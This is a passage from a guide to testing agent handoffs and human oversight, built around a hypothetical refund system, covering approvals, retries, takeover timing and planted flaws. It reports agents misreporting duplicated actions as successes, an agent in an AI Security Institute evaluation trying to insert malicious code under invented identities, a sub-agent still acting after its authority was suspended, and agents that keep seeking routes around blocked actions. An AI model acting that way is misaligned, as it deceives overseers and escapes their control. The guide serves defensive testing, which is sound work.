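A run passes only if both the handoff and the action are correct:

| Handoff | Refund agent's action | Result |
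|---|---|---|
| All four fields correct | Asks the approver | Pass |
| All four fields correct | Pays | Fail: the refund agent ignored the condition |
| A field missing or weakened | Asks the approver | Fail: the handoff is damaged, although no harm followed |
| A field missing or weakened | Pays | Fail: repair the handoff, then test the refund agent again |

Developers are most likely to dispute the third row, since the customer's case went where it should. The row should still count as a failure, because the same handoff could result in a payment with a different model or a busier prompt.

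Before changing anything, the tester should find out whether the condition was missing, went to the wrong agent, or arrived but had no effect, a distinction made in *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026). *BRIDGE* also tests a repair by continuing the same faulty run with and without the repair and comparing the results. Here, the tester could save a damaged handoff, restore the stop status in one copy and run both. If the refund agent pays in both, the repair has not worked.

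As with cancellations, the strongest fix would be a block in the payment software. But unless the shop changes how it collects receipts, the software can't block anything until an agent recognises that a photograph of shoes is not a receipt.

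## Testing resumed work and pending approvals

A handoff can preserve every condition and still fail because something changes while the receiver is deciding. The approver in the refund system may take a minute or a day to answer. In that time, the refund agent may restart, a colleague may change the case, or the deadline may pass. A test in which the approver always answers immediately doesn't cover these cases.

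### How software pauses and resumes

When an agent has to wait for a person, the software usually saves a record of the task, called a checkpoint, and stops. When the answer arrives, the software loads the checkpoint, possibly on another machine, and continues. The checkpoint doesn't include anything that has changed since the pause.

Toolkits differ in where they resume paused work. In LangGraph, a developer divides a workflow into steps called nodes and can pause inside one. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the toolkit saves the state and waits indefinitely. When the workflow resumes, the node restarts from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If a node calls a smaller workflow and that workflow pauses, the calling node also restarts from its beginning. LangChain therefore advises developers to put actions with outside effects after the pause or in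 a separate node, and to make anything before the pause safe to repeat.

Rerunning a node can also undermine an approval. Suppose a node has a language model draft a letter, then pauses for a person to approve it. When the node resumes, the model drafts the letter again, and the new version may differ from the one the person read. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes needing such code to run only once so that a person can verify the work. The developer saw splitting each node in two as "ceremony forced by the runtime". The split is still worth making because the software then saves the draft before the pause.

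OpenAI's toolkit pauses at the tool call, and OpenAI says the resumed run continues where it left off. An approval normally covers one call, but a developer can extend it to every later call to the same tool in that run. This setting survives saving and reloading. In the refund system, it would let one approval of $250 cover every later payment in the run, which would break rule 6. A tester can check for this by having one run request two large refunds and confirming that it pauses twice.

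For long waits, OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the saved state, because developers may have changed the models, prompts or tools by the time the run resumes.

### Three failures around one refund

The timelines below are invented. In each, the refund agent asks for approval of a $250 refund at 09:00 on Monday and pauses, and the approver has 24 hours to answer.

| Repeated payment | Stale approval | Late reply |
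|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:00: The approver approves | Mon 09:05: The approver opens the request | Tue 09:00: The deadline passes and the duty manager takes over |
| Mon 10:01: The payment goes through, but the agent crashes before saving that fact | Mon 09:30: A colleague refunds $100 of the order by phone | Tue 09:20: The duty manager rejects the refund |
| Mon 10:05: The agent restarts from a checkpoint that shows an approved, unpaid case | Mon 10:00: The approver, still looking at the old screen, approves $250 | Tue 09:30: The approver finds the original email and clicks "approve" |
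| **Mon 10:06: The agent pays again, making $500** | **Mon 10:01: The agent pays, making $350 on a $250 order** | **Tue 09:31: The agent pays a refund that the manager rejected** |

Each failure needs its own fix in the software. Better instructions to the approver would not help much, because everyone here acts reasonably on the information they have.

### A unique key for each action

An idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request, can prevent repeated payments. The service carries out the first request with a given key and returns the original result for any repeat. If the restarted agent sends the same key, the customer receives the money only once.

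*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether it is enough for an agent to check if a payment went through before trying again. The study injected faults into 25,930 runs with nine models on simulated services such as billing and email, then counted the actions each service had carried out.

When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests went through. When the network delivered a single request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, because the agent saw an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

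Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicate actions when requests are delayed. Until a late request arrives, it looks exactly like a lost one to the agent. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually retry a lost request, so it will also retry one that is late enough, and the action will happen twice.

If the longest possible delay is short and known, waiting before the check works. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. Under the same varying delays, keys gave the right result in 92% of runs and took less than a minute on average.

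Across all the faults Li compared, offering keys on every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In the runs with late requests, agents that reused the original key never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key at first or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

The refund system therefore shouldn't rely on the language model to create the key. The software that coordinates the agents can create one for each case and save it before the first attempt to pay. Creating a new key after each restart wouldn't prevent duplicate refunds, and a key made from the customer's name and the amount would block a second, legitimate refund of the same size.

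The tester should stop the refund agent just before it sends the payment, just after the payment goes through, and just after it saves the result. After each restart, the payment log should show exactly one payment. The tester should also delay a payment request until after the retry. Another test should confirm that two separate $60 refunds to the same customer both go through. The tester should check the log rather than rely on the agent's own report, because Li's agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

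Retries that the agent doesn't control are also worth looking for. When Li added the kind of automatic retry that client software often performs, the share of runs with the right result fell from 72% to 50%. These percentages apply once a fault has occurred, and don't measure how often real services have such faults.

### A fresh check just before acting

A key doesn't help with a stale approval, because the agent sends only one payment. The remedy is to record what the approver saw and compare it with the current state at the moment of payment. LangChain similarly advises developers to reread prices, stock and policies after a long pause.

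*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a coding tool that runs several sessions at once. One session queued a change to a file for approval. Another session then got approval for its own change to the file and saved it. When the queued change was approved, the tool checked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permission was still valid. It did not check whether the file had changed, so the old edit overwrote the newer one. This happened in a single live run, which is enough to show that the failure is possible. After the researchers added a check that compared file versions, the tool blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in scripted tests.

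The refund system can give each case a version number that increases whenever the amount, the evidence or the payments change. The approval records the version the approver saw, and the payment software pays only if that version is still current. As with cancellations, the software has to check and pay in the same step. In the timeline, the colleague's $100 refund would increase the version number, and the $250 request would go back to the approver with the new facts.

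A version number for each case doesn't show changes to a limit that several cases share. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent asks a person to approve a purchase after nine credits of a budget have been spent. Another agent spends a credit while the person is deciding, so the purchase would exceed the budget. The software has to check the budget again when the answer arrives, or reserve the credits when it sends the request.

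How quickly an approval becomes outdated depends on the system. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace, with an automatic checker in place of a human approver. Of the actions that were acceptable when checked, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable eight steps later.

The researchers then estimated how long each approval would last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change. If a network may lose at most 10% of its messages, is losing 6%, and its loss rate has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval should last about four steps. Refusing approvals past their estimated life reduced the range to 0–1.8%.

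This works for quantities that change gradually, but an abrupt change can make the estimate wrong. A phone refund changes a case all at once, so a version check is better there. Shraga and colleagues' rule of counting an approval's age from the observation behind it still applies. By that rule, the stale approval in the timeline was 56 minutes old when the agent paid, although the approver had clicked approve only a minute earlier.

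An approval should also work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that ties an approval to the current state and marks it as used just before the action. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. A repeated attempt also fails because the approval is already marked as used. But if the software crashes after marking the approval and before paying, the payment may never be made. A restarted agent should therefore be able to retry the same payment with the same key, but not make a new one.

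To test the check, the tester pauses a case, changes any one fact that the approval depends on, and then approves the old request. The system should not make the payment. It should still pay if nothing has changed, or if the change is harmless, such as a corrected phone number. Without these two controls, a system that rejected every approval would pass the test.

### Expiry of approvals

A system can guard against late replies by accepting an answer only if it arrives before the deadline and the approver still holds the case. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that software "fail closed" if a review times out, meaning the action does not happen.

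The deadline must also survive a restart. If the timer is held only in the agent's memory, a crash would erase it or restart the 24 hours. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes time limits on human approval that continue through such disruptions.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gained a new way to pause for human input in July 2026. Many earlier systems kept a connection open while the person decided, so restarting the server could lose the pending request. Now a tool can end its reply with a request for input and a token, and the agent sends the token back with the person's answer.

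*Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates this with a script that deletes data from a database. The server signs a token containing the names of the database cluster and the script, and the time of issue. It refuses any token that is over five minutes old, has been altered, or doesn't match the new request.

These checks stop late answers but only partly address the other two failures. The token contains the script's name but not its contents, so someone could edit the script during those five minutes and the server would still accept the approval. The checks also would not stop an agent from using a valid token twice. Five minutes is far too short for an approver who has a day to answer.

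The path tests for the refund system already include an approval that arrives after the case has moved to the duty manager. The tester should add an approval that arrives just before the deadline, which should count, and one that arrives after the duty manager has decided, which should not. Restarting the system halfway through the wait should not change the deadline. The tester should also repeatedly send approvals exactly at the deadline and confirm that each case ends up with one holder. An approver who clicks too late should see that the case has moved to the duty manager. Otherwise they will believe they approved it, which breaks rule 3.

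### Moving approval outside the agent

In most agent systems, each application contains its own approval steps. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, April 2026) proposes a separate approval service that all agents share. An agent sends the service its proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. The service determines whether a person needs to decide and, if so, finds someone with the right role and contacts them. The agent then either checks repeatedly for the decision or gives the service an address to send it to.

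This lets a company set its approval thresholds in one place, so one agent doesn't ask at $100 while another asks at $500. It also gives the company one record of who approved what. A pending request can remain open after the agent that made it stops, provided the agent has saved the request's identifier.

The design does not prevent any of the three failures in the timelines, because it has no expiry for approvals, no fresh check of the state and no protection against repeated actions. Cheng and Cheng report no tests of it. If the service delivers a decision twice, an agent could pay twice. An agent that restarts before saving the identifier could submit a second request for the same refund. An agent that can pay without the service's permission could also skip the request, so the payment software should look up the approval itself. It should also check who gave the approval, because the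 service can return an automated decision as well as a person's.

Following LangChain's advice for separate approval services prevents duplicate approval requests. The workflow submits the request in one node, saves the request's identifier, and pauses in another node. When the workflow resumes, it looks up the decision instead of treating the resumption as an approval. If the decision is still pending, the workflow pauses again without sending a new request. A changed request needs a new approval.

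### When a different agent resumes the work

In the cases so far, the same agent resumed its own task. A different agent may have the files but not the reasons behind them. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work it takes to recover those reasons. They interrupted a coding agent on 75 real software problems, at 181 points such as its first edit or first test result. A new agent then took over with either the same files alone or the files plus the full log, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields.

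Giving the new agent some history cut the median number of actions and responses by 20% to 59%, depending on the model and the form of the history. The gain in problems solved was less consistent, ranging from 1.1 to 14.9 percentage points. For two of the three receiving models, the gains from summaries and notes were small enough to be due to chance. A test that records only whether the new agent finished would therefore miss most of the benefit of a good handoff.

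The solved rates also need careful interpretation, because at 61 of the 181 points the first agent had already solved the problem and the new one only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the 110 points where work remained, agents with only the files solved 14% to 24% of the problems, and those with the best form of history solved 24% to 28%.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, August 2026) examined switches between a cheap model and a stronger one on 500 coding tasks. It used two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. It tested seven switch points, the latest at the median number of steps the starting model takes on tasks of similar difficulty. The model taking over always received the edited files. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

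| | Claude, cheap to strong | Claude, strong to cheap | GPT, cheap to strong | GPT, strong to cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Switch with giver's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
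| Switch with receiver's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Switch with no history | 72.4%, $0.81 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Abandon and restart with strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | – | 83.7%, $0.51 | – |

The results for a single model vary between columns because each column includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

When a strong model took over from a cheap one, discarding everything and starting again worked better than continuing with the full history. For the Claude pair, restarting was also cheaper. For the GPT pair, it solved far more tasks but cost 15 cents more. When the cheap model took over from the strong one, it did worst without the history. The restart figures are calculated from existing runs, on the assumption that a fresh attempt does as well as the strong model did alone. That seems reasonable for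 coding tasks that start from a clean copy of the files.

The two studies appear to disagree about the full log, which gave the highest solved rates in *Handoff Debt*. A likely reason is that the receivers there were open models of roughly similar size to the giver, so none was held back by a much weaker model's mistakes. The kind of task also matters. In Ganz and colleagues' tests, a strong Claude model that took over with the full history recovered 47% of its advantage over the cheap one in coding, but 86% in tasks whose requirements arrived gradually. A tester should therefore use the same models, direction of handoff and kind of work as in the real handoff.

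### Completing only what remains

Restarting a refund can pay a customer twice, whereas restarting a coding task wastes money. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) considers an agent that must pay an invoice and send the receipt. Another model takes over after the payment has gone through but before the receipt is sent. The new model must not pay again, choose a different invoice or declare the job finished.

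Deng and colleagues define the remaining work by three conditions: `Exec(σ; s) and Preserve(σ; F) and Complete(σ; O)`. The sequence of remaining steps (`σ`) must be possible from the current state (`s`), leave everything already fixed (`F`) unchanged, and complete everything still owed (`O`). A choice the user has confirmed counts as fixed even before anyone acts on it. In the refund system, if the approver has cut a refund to $200, a new agent can't reconsider the amount.

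Their method has three stages:

1. Software, with some help from a language model, lists what is fixed and what is owed, using the request, the history and the receipts from completed actions. It freezes this list before the new model proposes anything, so the new model can't drop a duty by forgetting it.
2. The new model plans all the remaining steps without changing the live system, working on a copy where one is available.
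3. Software compares the whole plan with the list before allowing any change. It then runs the steps and accepts the job as complete only when live receipts cover everything owed.

On five sets of tool-using tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.5 taking over succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. The combination cost 34.6% as much as GPT-5.5 alone on average. When GPT-5.5 took over directly, without the list and checks, the success rate was 58.9%. The takeover method was used in about 60% of tasks, so part of the saving comes from tasks that the cheaper model handled alone. Results also depend on which models are paired. Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol did 5 points worse than Sol alone.

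The method's weak point is its list of the lasting changes a task requires. In an audit, the lists included 62 of 68 such changes. Later checks blocked four of the six omissions, but in the other two cases, the system declared an unfinished task complete. The paper's proof that the method finishes the task correctly assumes a complete list, so a tester should compare the list with the original request by hand in a sample of cases.

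If a live step fails, the method stops without undoing the earlier steps. Any later attempt must start with a new list based on the new state, which is sensible because the old list no longer describes what has happened.

Restarting is safer when nothing outside the agents has changed and the earlier work is poor or hard to understand. Before the first payment request goes out, a new refund agent can reread the case from the beginning, but it should keep any decision the approver has made. Once a request has gone out, the agent should look up the payment by its key and continue from the result. If no reliable record exists, a person should find out whether the money was sent before any agent continues.

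Suppose the refund agent must also email the customer a confirmation. The tester stops it after the payment but before the email, and gives the case to a new agent. The new agent should send one email with the correct amount and make no payment. If the tester stops the first agent after the email, the new one should do nothing.

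## Testing whether a person can take over in time

A person can receive accurate information too late to use it. The takeover window is the time between the event that requires a person to act and the moment when acting no longer prevents harm. A tester has to find out how long that window is and how often people need more time than that.

### Response time

Sherry and Bashatah divide the response into three parts. Detection covers noticing the problem, making sense of it and deciding what to do. Reaction is the time the person takes to act, and machine response is the time the machine takes to carry out the command, such as the time a car takes to brake. At Nogales, the pilot failed at detection, so a quicker way to restart the engine would not have helped. For a remote operator, the link adds delay twice, once when the picture travels to the operator and again when the command travels back.

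An average response time is a poor guide to safety. Suppose the window is 30 seconds and response times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The average response comes five seconds before the deadline, but about 16% of responses come too late. Sherry and Bashatah would accept a failure rate below 0.1%. With the same response times, that would require a window of about 40.5 seconds. If the window stayed at 30 seconds, the designer would need to cut the average response time to about 14.5 seconds, assuming the same standard deviation.

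The window varies too, since hazards appear at different distances and speeds. If the window averages 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and is independent of the response time, the failure rate rises to about 24%. The tester should therefore compare the response time with the window in each run, instead of comparing the two averages. The actual failure rate may be higher than 24%, because real response times can have a long tail of very slow responses, especially when the automation disengages without indicating why.

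Measuring a rate as low as 0.1% with real people would take thousands of trials, so Sherry and Bashatah propose simulating the procedure. Each step gets a range of times that depends on how often the operator performs it and how visible its cue is. A cue can be clear, ambiguously labelled, lost in clutter, out of view or missing, in which case the operator has to remember the step. Sherry and Bashatah tried using Claude to turn a vehicle's user manual into steps, but the steps lacked their triggers, including the point at which the driver must take over immediately. A simulation built on them would therefore have no defined moment to start timing the driver.

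### When to start and stop the clock

US flight-test guidance makes test pilots wait before responding to a malfunction, because it assumes an ordinary pilot would need one second to detect the problem and three to react. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to a circular from July 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas a pilot on a passenger flight expects nothing to go wrong. A takeover test should therefore come without warning, after an uneventful period long enough for attention to drift.

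The tester should start timing at the event, even if the alarm sounds later, and stop when the danger has passed. A driver can touch the brake without taking over well. In three of the ten rear-end crashes described in the first section, the driver needed to brake harder, but all three drivers could have passed a test that stopped timing at the first touch of the pedal. The tester should keep recording braking, steering and lane position until the car is stable.

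Test results should account for people who never respond, because leaving them out of an average makes people look faster than they are. Of the 48 crashes that Sherry and Bashatah examined, 13 lacked usable data, in some cases because the operator never intervened. If 90 out of 100 people respond in time and the other 10 do nothing, the failure rate is 10%, however quick the 90 were.

Slow responses can also come from the organisation around the person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent misbehaved during a run. (The report uses "handoff" more broadly, to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents.) A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end for another two and a half hours. A drill that measured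 only how quickly somebody opened the alert would have recorded the three minutes and missed the two and a half hours in which the agent could have kept working.

Response times also depend on how many other items are waiting for review. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week. At that rate, they would need nearly two years to review an incident that raised 5,000 flags. Pistillo and colleagues concede that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

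The refund system has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose a faulty batch of shoes leads to 400 requests at the start of a working day, and each takes three minutes to review. The approver can answer 160 in an eight-hour day. After 24 hours, the other 240 go to the duty manager, who can answer another 160. The last 80 close unpaid and unreviewed after the second deadline. A test that sends one request at a time would not reveal this problem.

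### Testing the briefing

People spend much of the detection time finding out what has already happened, and a good briefing can shorten it. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine a system's logs with the outgoing person's account. The logs are precise but incomplete, and people remember things the logs omit, though sometimes wrongly.

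The study, from August 2026, had 13 students play a game set in a simplified hospital. Each had ten minutes to fetch medicine and carry messages for five patients, with a memory task halfway through as a distraction. Nobody could finish, and each student then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who knew nothing about the game. The logs recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so only the student knew what a patient had asked for. This produced 13 task states, each with a log and a human report.

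The researchers' software turned both sources into short facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1", and marked each fact as confirmed by both, found in only one, or disputed. It removed facts that later events had made outdated, and a language model wrote the briefing from the rest.

Bishop and colleagues scored a briefing's usefulness by estimating how much searching it would save its reader. They assigned values to knowing where a patient was, what the patient needed and where to get it, based on the effort of finding out each one. They scored misinformation by estimating how much effort false statements would waste. The combined score in the table adds the searching still left to three times the misinformation score, so lower is better. All figures are medians.

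| Briefing | Searching saved | Cost of misinformation | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 159 | 136 | 1,151 |
| Log and report, reconciled by the software | 549 | 46 | 370 |
| Log and report, given to a language model in one prompt | No clear difference from reconciled | 180 | 773 |
| Log alone | Less than reconciled | 0 | 275 |

Reconciling the sources saved far more searching than the student's report did and introduced about a third as much misinformation. But the log alone had the lowest combined penalty, because it introduced almost no false statements. The researchers chose the weight of three by hand and don't base their conclusions on the combined penalty, but a tester still has to choose a weight. Where a false statement could lead to the wrong treatment or an irreversible payment, a shorter briefing taken from the log may be better.

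Whether the extra software helps also depends on the language model. These results come from GPT-4.1 mini. With the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the single prompt did better, with a combined cost of 203 compared with 233 for the reconciled version. The facts' recorded sources are still useful for checking a briefing afterwards, but the briefings did not show them, so a reader could not tell a confirmed fact from one student's memory.

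The study scored the contents of the briefings but didn't give them to a second player to resume the game, so it doesn't establish that a better score leads to a faster or safer takeover. The scoring also gave no credit for advice, which made up 35% of the clauses in the average student's report. A warning such as "focus on one patient at a time" might help a successor more than another room number.

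A tester can fill this gap by putting a real receiver at the end of the handoff. In the refund system, the receiver could be a duty manager who takes over a $250 request after 24 hours:

1. Prepare a case with known facts. The customer is new, the receipt is missing, and a colleague has already refunded $100 by phone.
2. Show the manager only the briefing. Ask what the shop has paid, what is missing, when the next deadline falls and what happens if the manager does nothing.
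3. Let the manager open the full record and settle the case. Log every lookup, the time to a correct decision and any wrong action.
4. Give the same case to other managers with the raw log or no briefing. One manager can't do all the versions, because they would remember the facts.
5. In one version, include a false statement, such as "receipt verified", and see whether the manager checks it.

The questions in step 2 show whether a manager who decided badly had understood the briefing. The false statement matters because a fluent briefing may discourage people from looking at the evidence.

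### Whether an approval is a real decision

A person can answer in good time and still leave the decision to the agent. Anthropic tested how often this happens among experts, in a trial that it describes in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) and reports in full in a paper by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

Fifty analysts experienced in inferring cause and effect from data used the coding agent Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. The evaluation involved four choices, such as how to measure a farm's productivity and whether to count every farm or only those enrolled. Each choice had two defensible options, and the analysts did not know that a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly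 for its side and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates of 81% to 92% for the individual choices.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had less effect. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts backed expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. If an approver sees only the last step, earlier choices may therefore have already settled the result.

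The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this, so asking approvers whether they think for themselves is a poor test. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The 86% does not establish that people will rubber-stamp what agents propose, although Pistillo and colleagues cite it as a reason to worry about this. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst persuaded by a good argument has still made a decision. The researchers had also given the agents stronger preferences than they might normally have, and UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered only one task. A further 11 analysts chose to work without an agent,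 and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50. The 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is not fair, but it gives no reason to think the agent made the work worse.

The trial does undermine the idea that a person's approval independently confirms the agent's view. A tester can measure how much a particular system's recommendations influence approvers by assigning the recommendations at random, as the trial did. In the refund system, the tester could collect old cases on which experienced staff disagreed and randomly label each one "approve" or "reject" as the agent's recommendation. Using old cases ensures that no real customer loses money because of a random recommendation. If approvers accept 85% of the cases marked "approve" and 35% of those marked "reject", the recommendation is shifting the approval rate by 50 percentage points.

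### How oversight wears people down

Deference may grow with time on the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when a rare failure requires them to take over.

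In their account, agents add to the problem by repeatedly asking for approval and by producing plans and logs faster than anyone can read them. People respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests. Training the agent on people's approvals may then teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next approval even less careful.

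The paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on studies of automation and AI use and on people's descriptions of their own fatigue, and it presents the training loop as a possibility. The Anthropic trial provides evidence that the agent influenced analysts, but it can't show whether they declined over time, because they deferred to the agent within a single task that took a median of 65 minutes. A tester looking for decline would have to measure the same approvers at the start and end of a shift, and again after several months.

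Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise as they unfold.
- **Better explanations will solve the problem.** They agree that these would help, but explanations take attention to read and can make people trust an agent too much.
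- **Better-aligned agents will need less oversight.** They reply that the training often relies on human ratings, and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these discourage scrutiny.

The reply about adaptation is the weakest, because people may well learn to oversee agents better with practice. Only repeated measurements would show whether they do.

One remedy the paper suggests is pre-commitment, in which the approver records a decision before seeing the agent's. The trial suggests this may not stop the agent from swaying the approver. According to Mediafax, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Pre-commitment is still useful to a tester because it records how often the agent changes the approver's mind.

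An organisation can use other remedies that don't depend on the approver's judgement in the moment, such as rotating people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and making sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from it. It can also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, though the approver may just have become quicker at the job.

### Planting flawed proposals

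A more direct test is to send approvers a proposal they should reject. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies report the share of deliberately flawed proposals that their staff override when making decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model. They also suggest planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

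Other industries already test their workers on cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice them, and US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiner already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents. Anthropic said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

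The two measures can give different results. Suppose automated monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, and reviewers correctly identify 80% of those they see. A test of the reviewers alone gives 80%, but the monitors and reviewers together catch only 72% of the flaws. Fewer than 0.01% of agent actions at these companies reach a human safety reviewer, so what the monitors miss may matter more than how alert the reviewers are.

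In the refund system, a planted request might list a receipt as attached when the attachment is a photograph of shoes. Another might be for $250 on a $150 order. The payment software has to recognise these requests and block payment, because some approvers will miss the flaws. Each flawed request also needs a similar but valid request as a control.

The method has several weaknesses:

- Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many real flaws they would catch. Planting flaws rarely, and basing them on real cases, makes them harder to recognise.
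- Testers can plant only the flaws they think of. An approver who spots missing receipts may still miss a well-forged one.
- Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Once people's pay depends on the score, they have a reason to learn what planted flaws look like instead of how to read a request.

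For that last reason, the first response to a missed flaw should be a break, a rotation or more training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, along with a check of the screen the approver was using. If most approvers miss the same flaw, the cause is more likely to be the screen than the approvers.

### Taking control back

Rejecting a proposal stops one action, but sometimes a person has to take the whole task away from the agent. The interface should show which of these each button does. Pistillo and colleagues point out that even monitors that can block an agent generally block single actions, so the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing. The refund screen therefore needs separate commands to reject a payment, take over a case and stop every agent.

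The screen also has to show whether a command has worked. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another agent, to which the first had delegated part of the job, keeps changing shipments through a separate service. By the time the operator finds out, it is too late to cancel safely. This breaks rule 3 because the operator believes the system has stopped when it hasn't. A better screen would show "stopping" until the services that carry out the actions confirm they have cut off access, and only then "stopped".

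The tester should take control while the agent is partway through a task and check what happens to work already under way. Payments the agent has prepared but not sent should not go out, and the screen should list any that have already gone out. If a request was on its way when the person took over, the screen should show its result as unknown until the software has looked up the request by its key.

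Agents started by other agents are easy to miss during a takeover. Suppose the refund agent has asked a sub-agent to email the customer, and a staff member then takes over the case because the receipt looks forged. If the sub-agent keeps running, it may promise the customer a refund that the staff member is about to refuse. The coordinating software should record which agent started which, and a takeover should remove the authority of the original agent and all its sub-agents.

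During a cybersecurity evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and they took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to get the change approved, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute found no resulting harm. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That is reasonably quick, but the whole response took longer because the hour doesn't include the time before detection.

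### Giving control back to the agent

When the person has finished, the agent's information about the task is out of date. The person needs to brief the agent but may not think to write a briefing for a machine. Logs can supply part of it, but they won't include what a staff member learned or promised on the phone.

A simple test is to change something important while a person has control. For example, a staff member takes over a $250 case, pays the customer $100 by phone, agrees that the shop will pay the rest after the shoes arrive, and returns the case. The agent should then treat $150 as the amount still owed and not pay it until the shoes arrive. An approval from before the takeover should no longer count, for the reasons given for stale approvals.

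The agent should also regain control only when the staff member releases the case and the software confirms that the agent has loaded the current record. The tester can check this by leaving a case untouched for longer than the agent's usual timeout, since a timer meant to reassign abandoned cases might return the case to the agent while the person is still thinking. If the staff member goes home without releasing the case, rule 5 requires a named fallback, which should probably be another person.

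### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The article argues that agents should have no access to systems until they pass the drill, and that the drill should cover agents working as a team.

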